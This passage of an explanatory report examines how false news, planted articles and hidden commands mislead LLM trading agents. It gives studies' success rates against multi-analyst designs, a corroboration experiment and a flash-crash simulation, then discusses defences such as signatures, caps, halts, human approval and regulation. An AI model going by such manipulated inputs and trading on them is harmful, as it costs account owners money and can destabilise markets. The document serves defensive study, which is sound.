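Na and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is inherently robust. The majority vote was the best defence against attempts to make the system sell and the worst against attempts to make it buy. On 44.6% of the days that counted for the buying attacks, at least one honest analyst was already voting to buy, so the attacker needed only one more of the three votes. As with votes among groups of posts, the protection depends on how much the honest voters agree. When the attacker corrupted two of the analysts,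 the false-news and hidden-command attacks each succeeded 68.7% of the time.

The version in which one agent combines the reports resembles Wang and Saxena's aggregator, yet it was the weakest against both selling attacks. The two tests used different prompts, attacks and scoring, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the 9% may depend on details of Wang and Saxena's system as well as its arrangement.

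The ranking also changed with the language model. With Qwen3-235B, false news meant to prompt selling succeeded most often, 29.0% of the time, when analysts revised their reports after reading one another's. Na and colleagues suggest that these revisions spread the false news, much as debate did in Wang and Saxena's test.

Using several analysts helped on average. With GPT-4.1, attacks aimed at buying succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single agent and 29.1 to 48.1% of the time against the four multi-analyst arrangements. With Qwen, the rates were 87.9% for a single agent and 60.1 to 82.2% for the others. These averages include an attack that rewrites the market analyst's instructions, which someone who can only post could not do.

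In Na and colleagues' backtest with GPT-4.1, the majority vote earned the most without an attack, but an attack also reduced its returns the most. Its lead over a buy-and-hold strategy fell from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3 when false news urged buying. The lead of the version with one combining agent fell less, from 5.4 points to 1.4.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* shows how separate sources can limit the damage when an attacker controls only one. In its test, the attacker planted bad news about Apple in 15 to 75% of the posts that the social media analyst read, while two other analysts read genuine news and company data. The test used GPT-4o-mini and covered November 2021.

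A single agent that read everything lost 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points of return to the attack. With three analysts reporting to one coordinator, the loss was 0.6 to 4.4 points. Two more elaborate designs never lost more than 1.3 points:

- One has a coordinator that looks only for good news and another that looks only for bad news. A third coordinator then combines their reports.
- The other has three coordinators, each concentrating on a different pair of sources. A final coordinator gives less weight to outliers and more to views on which the others agree.

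In the design with pairs, the coordinator that compared news with company data barely changed its forecast, because neither of its sources was under attack. The advantage of these designs over a single agent also held with a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

But the test covered only Apple's stock for one month. The share price rose that month, so a system that ignored bad news would have done well whether the news was true or false. The attack appeared to improve the Sharpe ratio of both elaborate designs with GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that a month is too short for that measure to mean much. The attacker also followed a fixed script and never tried to reach a second source.

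### Ten articles from one author

Corroboration requires independent sources, and a language model may not be able to tell whether its sources are independent. *The Corroboration Illusion* tests this with 500 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For each question, the forecaster searches 17.4 million news articles, summarises the most relevant results, and takes the median of five probability estimates. The researchers used a separate prompt to generate false articles and added them to the collection being searched.

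They then counted how many forecasts crossed 50% in the attacker's direction, excluding those already on that side. One false article flipped 56%, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%.

The false claims did not cause all of these flips. About 12% of forecasts flipped when the researchers simply reran the forecaster, and five balanced articles on the same topic flipped 30% of forecasts towards "yes". Five false articles flipped 44 percentage points more than that. The forecasters used small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models might be misled less often.

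One version of the forecaster had instructions to treat single-source reports sceptically, but five false articles still flipped 77% of its forecasts. This version also kept fewer articles, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. The instruction could hardly have helped much, though, because the false articles didn't appear to come from a single source. One program wrote them all, but they took different angles, such as a breaking report or an expert round-up, and quoted officials and analysts.

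The number of articles reporting a claim is misleading because some may simply repeat others. Suppose the chance that a chief executive has been arrested is 1% before any report. A source always reports a real arrest, and when there has been no arrest, it wrongly reports one 2% of the time. After one report, the chance of a real arrest is about 34%. After a second report from a source whose errors are independent, it is about 96%. But if the second source repeats whatever the first one publishes, the chance stays at 34%, as it would after ten such copies.

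*The Corroboration Illusion* also tests a forecaster that makes a separate estimate from each article, plus one without any article, and takes the median. One false article then flipped only 18% of forecasts, close to the 12 to 13% that flipped by chance. Five false articles flipped 52%, because they often outnumbered the genuine ones. If the forecaster had recognised that all five came from one author and given them one vote, they would have had only the influence of a single article.

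It is difficult to tell when several reports share one origin. Near-duplicate detection finds copies but misses a rumour that has been reworded. A program can follow links and credits back to the earliest report and count origins instead of articles, but many writers don't credit their source. It is safer for the operator to decide in advance which sources have their own access to the facts. For an arrest, these might include the police, court records, the company and a news agency with a reporter on the case. Two websites that republish the same agency's stories should count as one source.

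Respected outlets can rely on the same false source. In 2000, a hoaxer sent a false press release about the technology company Emulex to a commercial distributor, and financial news services repeated it. According to Wang and Saxena, the hoax cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena gave the release to the three 2026 models they had tested on a rumoured investigation, and all three sold their whole position.

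Wang and Saxena recommend that trading agents corroborate claims across separate feeds, but they have not tested this. A test would need to include both false reports that reach several outlets and true reports that begin with only one.

### What a signature proves

A statement's origin is easiest to verify when the company issuing it signs it digitally. The company keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes a short fingerprint of the statement and uses the private key to turn that fingerprint into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if someone has changed the text, for example from "profit" to "loss".

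A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the statement is true or that the person had permission to use the key. The reader also has to know that the public key belongs to the company, because an impostor could sign a false statement with their own key. Wang and Saxena therefore exclude self-signed posts from the sources they would let an agent trust.

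Official filings offer a similar check without requiring the reader to handle keys. US-listed companies publish their reports through EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, which gives each filing an identification number. If a post claims that a company has filed a report, a program can look for it there. This catches an invented filing, but not a false one submitted to the system. In 2015, someone used EDGAR to announce a takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon from a fictitious investment firm, and Avon's share price jumped. A program should therefore also check who submitted the filing.

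An authenticated newswire sends its headlines to subscribers over a connection that verifies the sender. This is much stronger evidence of origin than a publisher's name on an article that a program found on the web, because anyone can write that name. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, spoofed names completely defeated a list of approved publishers, and the paper recommends signed feeds or verified web domains instead. But an authenticated connection only shows that the newswire sent the story. The Emulex release would have passed this check, because the distributor really did send it.

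A hijacked account causes the same problem. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. The tweet would have passed a check of the account's identity, because the account was genuine.

If the agency had signed its tweets with a key stored separately from its Twitter password, the hackers would have had to steal the key as well to produce a valid signature. Checking other news organisations' reports could also have exposed the hoax, since they had reporters at the White House.

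### Rumours that nobody can confirm yet

Some claims are much easier to verify than others. Wang and Saxena tested their GPT-4o-mini agent on 15 stocks with short false reports of 22 kinds of event. The success rates below come from their tests, and the last column shows where an operator might look for confirmation.

| False report | Decisions changed | Possible confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| New export controls | 87% | The government department responsible |
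| Approval of a drug | 80% | The US drug regulator or the company |
| Share purchase by an executive | 78% | An EDGAR filing, usually due within two business days |
| Friendly takeover talks | 78% | Often none until the companies announce a deal |
| Investigation by the securities regulator | 29% | Often none, since investigations are usually confidential |
| Growing optimism about the stock | 29% | None |

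Many of the most effective false reports describe events that an official source could confirm. These reports also give the attacker more control over which way the agent trades. When an attack changed the agent's decision, the new decision matched the attacker's intended direction 87% of the time overall, but only 52% of the time for vague stories about mood. An attacker who wants a particular trade therefore has a reason to invent a specific event, which is easier for the operator to check.

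Takeover talks are the hard case because a true rumour may circulate for days before either company says anything, and an agent that acts only on signed statements will miss it. Even when a company must report an event on EDGAR, it often has four business days to do so. Wang and Saxena acknowledge this drawback, which arises because genuine early rumours are unsigned, as false ones are.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how many such reports are true and how much profit remains after confirmation. Suppose that trading immediately gains 5% on a true report and loses 5% on a false one. Waiting avoids the loss but leaves a gain of only 1% on a true report. If q is the share of reports that are true, trading immediately is better when

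5q − 5(1 − q) > q

which means that q has to be above about 56%. If waiting preserved a gain of 3%, the threshold would rise to about 71%. These figures assume that every true report eventually receives confirmation and no false one does. An operator could estimate q from old rumours of the same kind, but attackers may produce more false ones once they learn that the agent trades on them. The operator can also trade a smaller amount while waiting.

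### Source checks in 2026

Academic trading systems make little use of these checks. Wang and Saxena rated 15 designs. None both checks a report's origin and looks for confirmation from other sources before trading, and none received full marks for protecting its information sources. Commercial firms may do better, but they have little reason to publish their methods.

Wang and Saxena write that the infrastructure for acting only on issuer-signed claims does not exist yet, and most posts and headlines do lack a signature that a trading agent could check. But an operator can already look up EDGAR filings, read announcements on regulators' sites and take news directly from an authenticated feed. A program could use these sources to check a reported drug approval or share purchase, while treating a takeover rumour as unconfirmed.

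## Limiting the trade when the text cannot be trusted

An operator who can't confirm a takeover rumour can still decide how much money to risk on it. Trading controls limit what the model can do after it processes the text. They include order size caps, delays before orders go out, loss limits, automatic halts and human approval. Most of them work without anyone knowing whether a post is false, so they can limit the damage from attacks that get past every other defence, but they also hold back trades based on true reports.

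### What a cap saves and what it costs

A position cap limits how much a claim can change the agent's holdings. Suppose an account has $20,000 of buying power and the operator lets an unverified claim move at most 10% of it. A false post can then trigger a purchase of at most $2,000, and if the price falls 5% afterwards, the account loses $100. Without the cap it would lose about $800, because false good news led the agent in Wang and Saxena's backtest to take positions of about $16,000. In general, the loss is at most

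c · B · m

where c is the capped share, B is the buying power and m is the adverse price move. The cap doesn't limit m, so a 50% fall would still cost $1,000.

The $800 is an unusually bad outcome. In the same backtest, a single false post left accounts with slightly more money on average, $30 for good news and $125 for bad news, because ordinary price movements were much larger than the effect of one trade.

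The cap should apply to the total of all trades that are based on unverified claims. If it applies to each post separately, ten false posts can use up the whole $20,000. The cap should also cover sales, since an agent that owns $16,000 of a stock can sell all of it on a false report without using any buying power.

The cap can rise as the evidence improves. In Wang and Saxena's example defence, it is proportional to the item's trust score, which runs from 0 to 1. If the cap is the score times $20,000 of buying power, a score of 0.1 allows $2,000 and a score of 0.8 allows $16,000. The score should depend on checks the operator's program has made, such as finding a matching official filing. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute because hidden text made o3 more confident on average in Rizvani and colleagues' tests.

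Wang and Saxena expect operators to adopt such limits before most other defences, but they haven't tested them. The attack success rate would be a poor measure of how well the limits work. In their study, 95.1% of the 2,730 successful attacks changed the agent's action, such as from holding to selling. A cap would shrink the resulting order, but the attack would still count as a success. A useful test would measure how much money each false post puts at risk.

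On a true report that moves the price by 5%, the same cap reduces the gain from $800 to $100. The operator can buy the rest after confirmation, but most of the gain may be gone by then. With the earlier figures for waiting, the cap raises average profit only if fewer than about 56% of such reports are true, the same threshold as for not trading until confirmation. Gains and losses are both proportional to the size of the order, so either a full order or none gives the highest average profit. A small order makes sense mainly because the operator doesn't know what share of reports is true, and an attacker can lower that share.

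### Telling the agent to be careful

An operator could instead ask the model to trade cautiously. Wang and Saxena tested this by setting their GPT-4o-mini agent to an aggressive, medium or conservative mode in its prompt. They ran ten false reports three times on each of five stocks and counted how often the agent's decision changed.

| Stocks | Aggressive | Medium | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
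| Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia (agent would have held) | 66% | 45% | 0% |
| Tesla and Amazon (agent was about to buy) | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| All five | 70% | 55% | 28% |

Conservative mode stopped every attack (a 0% success rate) on the three stocks that the agent would have left alone, but it gave no protection for the two it was about to buy. For Tesla, attacks succeeded more often in conservative mode (70%) than in aggressive mode (50%). The 0% rate is hard to interpret because the test included no true reports, and a conservative agent that was going to hold might ignore those too.

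### Limits missing from 15 published designs

Ordinary code between the model and the broker can limit trades. It checks each order against fixed numbers and the broker's own prices, and rejects any that breaks a limit. Since this code doesn't use news or posts as input, a false post can't exempt an order from the limits.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena looked for such limits in 15 academic designs selected from 127 candidate papers. They rated each design on how well it predicts a crash, reacts to one, limits losses and recovers. No design received full credit on any measure, and 12 received no credit on at least one. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, which takes over four minutes in TradingAgents.

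These ratings involve judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same designs, 53% of its individual ratings differed from theirs. A design could also earn no credit for a control that the running system has but its paper didn't mention.

Seven of the 15 designs have published code, and none of the seven enforces a limit outside the model, such as a position cap or a stop-loss, which automatically sells a stock once its price falls to a set level. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the language model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent's code contains a stop-loss strategy that the program never calls. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a risk agent, but its code has neither.

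None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so the missing limits do no harm while the programs remain research prototypes. Anyone who connected one to a real account would need to add the limits.

### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to find out what happens when many agents without such limits own the same stock. The stock is worth $100 and trades for an hour in one-second steps. Each second, its price changes by

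ΔP = λ · (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

Here λ is the effect of one share on the price. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when prices swing. Value traders, who know the stock is worth $100, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that.

Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, with the agents' decisions staggered. The agents buy and sell with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena measured for GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ten minutes into the hour, a false report of an investigation by the securities regulator reaches about 14 in 15 agents.

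Wang and Saxena call a price fall of at least 5% a flash crash. This happened in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents used. With 400, the price fell by about 9.6% on average, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings.

The speed of the selling explains most of the price drop. About 373 of the 400 DeepSeek agents see the report and sell 300 shares each within 240 seconds, a combined 467 shares a second. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, so they match that rate only when the price is about $5.80 below $100. Bunched orders and the rising price impact push it lower still. A seller who spread 120,000 shares, slightly more than these agents sell, over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%.

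A crash is more likely because all the agents are assumed to own the same stock, read the same headline and sell everything in one order. In one variation, each agent had its own decision cycle of 60 to 600 seconds. This reduced the crash rate with 400 agents to 13%, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

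The simulated market is also thin, and it takes more agents to crash a deeper one. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the AI trading accounts Robinhood reported, though the comparison assumes that all of them trade one stock on one model's decisions. The simulation leaves out people and other programs that might join the selling or recognise the hoax, so it is better suited to comparing controls than to predicting how often real markets would crash.

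### Which controls worked in the simulation

Wang and Saxena tested three controls. The first, an automatic halt, freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within one minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. The second, a set of hard limits, caps each position at 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Neither calls the language model. The third makes the agent wait for a second source before it acts on a headline.

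The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. It covers the false headline, a large sale over ten minutes, and a crash that the agents do not start.

| Controls | False headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
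| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Together, the halt and hard limits prevented the crash, but not quite all of the price fall. The halt accounted for most of this effect after the headline. With hard limits alone, 6% of headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. Requiring a second source completely stopped the headline's effect but didn't help when agents were reacting to falling prices.

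These results assume that every agent has the controls. If only one operator installs a halt, it protects only the orders that operator's agent has yet to send. If that agent is among the first to sell, the halt comes too late because the price hasn't fallen yet. A cap is therefore more dependable for a single operator, because it applies before the price moves.

The halt also sometimes stops trading unnecessarily. In an hour without a shock, it stopped the 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, or for about six minutes. It stopped the Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations lowered these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 halts per hour. Real markets would probably have more false halts, because large price jumps are more common in them than under the bell curve that the simulation uses for random noise.

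US exchanges have their own pause, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. Trading never paused in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and the price never stayed at the limit for 15 seconds.

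### Stopping the agent or selling its shares

When an account reaches its loss limit, the operator's program can either stop the agent from trading or sell the account's holdings. Selling prevents further losses on that stock, but it can cause a crash when many agents do it. In the simulation, stop-losses at 3% turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than half, because each round of sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger the next agents' stop-losses.

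One small account's sales wouldn't move the price of a large stock. But a stop-loss still works badly after false news, because it sells while the price is down and the account misses the recovery.

Stopping the agent can lose money when bad news is true, because the account keeps shares that may continue to fall. Wang and Saxena tested this with true news that lowered the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1% below its new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held the stock. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. However, the value fell only once in this test and then stayed constant. A halt would cost more if bad news kept arriving for days, so someone has to review the position afterward.

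### Real hoaxes by the clock

The false Emulex press release, issued on the morning of 25 August 2000, said that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. After news services repeated the story, the share price fell by roughly 60% within 16 minutes, and Nasdaq halted trading. The company denied the story, and the shares recovered most of the loss that day.

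A ten-minute delay might have made things worse for an agent that owned the stock. After the delay, the agent would have found several news services carrying the story and a collapsing price, and might have sold near the bottom. Waiting for a statement from Emulex would have worked. A cap would have worked too, because an agent that held $16,000 of shares and could sell only $2,000 of them would have kept the rest through the recovery. If the release had been true, the other $14,000 of shares would have lost about $8,400 in those 16 minutes.

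The Associated Press hoax was over much sooner. The false tweet appeared at 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, and the S&P 500 fell by about 1% in three minutes. The agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within about ten minutes of the tweet. Neither a 3% loss limit on an index fund nor a 5% exchange limit would have triggered. Waiting ten minutes and then checking again would have avoided the trade. A delay without a second check can do harm, because an agent that took four minutes to produce a decision could have sold close to the lowest price. If the reported explosions had been real, waiting would have cost at least the first 1%, or $160 on a $16,000 position.

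Wang and Saxena replayed this tweet and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. GPT-5.6 Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions, usually with the explanation that the news needed confirmation. On the tweet, DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 96%. However, Luna can't be relied on to delay a trade, because it sold everything on the Emulex release, which looked official.

On 7 April 2025, a false headline claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. It spread on X, and major news outlets repeated it. US share prices jumped within minutes, then fell back after the White House called the report fake news. Wang and Saxena's halt would have missed the jump, because it reacts only to falling prices. To protect against false good news, a halt must also react to rising prices. Checking that several news outlets carried the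 story would not have helped, but waiting for the White House to respond would have.

Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day. An agent limited to buying $2,000 of an index fund instead of $16,000 before the rise would have missed a gain of $1,330. But this announcement came from the president's own account, so a cap tied to verification could have risen at once, while a fixed cap would have stayed as low as it was for the false announcement.

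A case that Chinese regulators punished in August 2026 involved much less publicity. According to 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), an investor used AI tools to write false articles about a producer of soda ash, an industrial chemical. On 28 November 2023, four articles claimed that a boiler failure had stopped production for at least six months. Two days later, another 13 claimed that an earthquake had damaged the factory. By the day after each batch appeared, the first had 2,061 views and the second had 6,733. The investor traded soda-ash futures during this period and made 85,000 yuan. The regulator confiscated this profit and fined the investor 400,000 yuan.

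The articles had so few readers that they may not have moved the price sharply enough to trigger a halt. A cap would still have limited an agent's trade, and a delay would have given its operator time to check with the company, as some investors did. If the factory really had closed for six months, waiting a day would probably have lost only part of the profit, because the shortage would have lasted much longer than the first reaction to the news.

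### Asking a person to approve the order

A person who reviews orders before they are placed can reject one that makes little sense even if it breaks no fixed limit. Waiting for approval delays the trade, and the delay is long if the agent trades at night while its owner is asleep. Requests that nobody answers should expire, because if those orders went through anyway, an attacker could avoid review by posting when the owner is unlikely to respond.

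An approver who sees only "sell 300 shares because the chief executive has been arrested" has no more evidence than the model had. The request should also show who reported the arrest, which checks the program made and how much money is at stake. Having to approve every small order would encourage people to approve without reading, so it makes sense to combine approval with a cap. In the $20,000 account, the agent could trade up to $2,000 by itself and request approval for anything larger.

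Wang and Saxena recommend requiring two signals to approve large or urgent orders and letting a person withdraw the agent's trading authority at any time. They did not test how well people would spot false reports. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut down their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

### What the rules require

US and EU rules already require some of these controls for conventional automated trading. Under Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brokers with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed credit or capital limits set in advance. These limits apply whatever the reason for an order, so a $16,000 purchase based on a false post would normally pass in an account with $20,000 of buying power.

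MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any individual parameter of an order, such as its price or size (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026). The RTS 6 technical standards require firms to test their algorithms before using them, check orders before they go out, monitor trading in real time and keep records. Firms must also have a kill function that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders. It can't reverse completed trades, so during a campaign of false posts it would stop later purchases but not undo the first.

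Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI explicitly, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing on how national regulators should supervise these controls. ESMA expects firms to consider AI in their annual self-assessments. Firms also remain fully responsible for algorithms they get from others, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes. Human approval doesn't exempt a firm from the rules. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that trading still counts as algorithmic when people intervene, as long as the computer determines part of the order.

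US guidance on AI agents is less settled. The guidance issued in April 2026 for banks on managing the risks of their models does not cover generative or agentic AI. But the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 report about agents that act without human validation or exceed their authority, according to Baker Donelson's *FINRA's GenAI playbook*.

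FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests that firms keep detailed activity logs, specify who can shut an agent down, and give agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). An agent without access to trading systems could recommend an order, but a person or a separate program would have to place it. This is much stricter than Robinhood's arrangement, which lets customers' agents trade for them.

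The rules for brokers and investment firms also don't require retail customers to cap their own agents. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC how it views such agents. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, their concerns included brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability.
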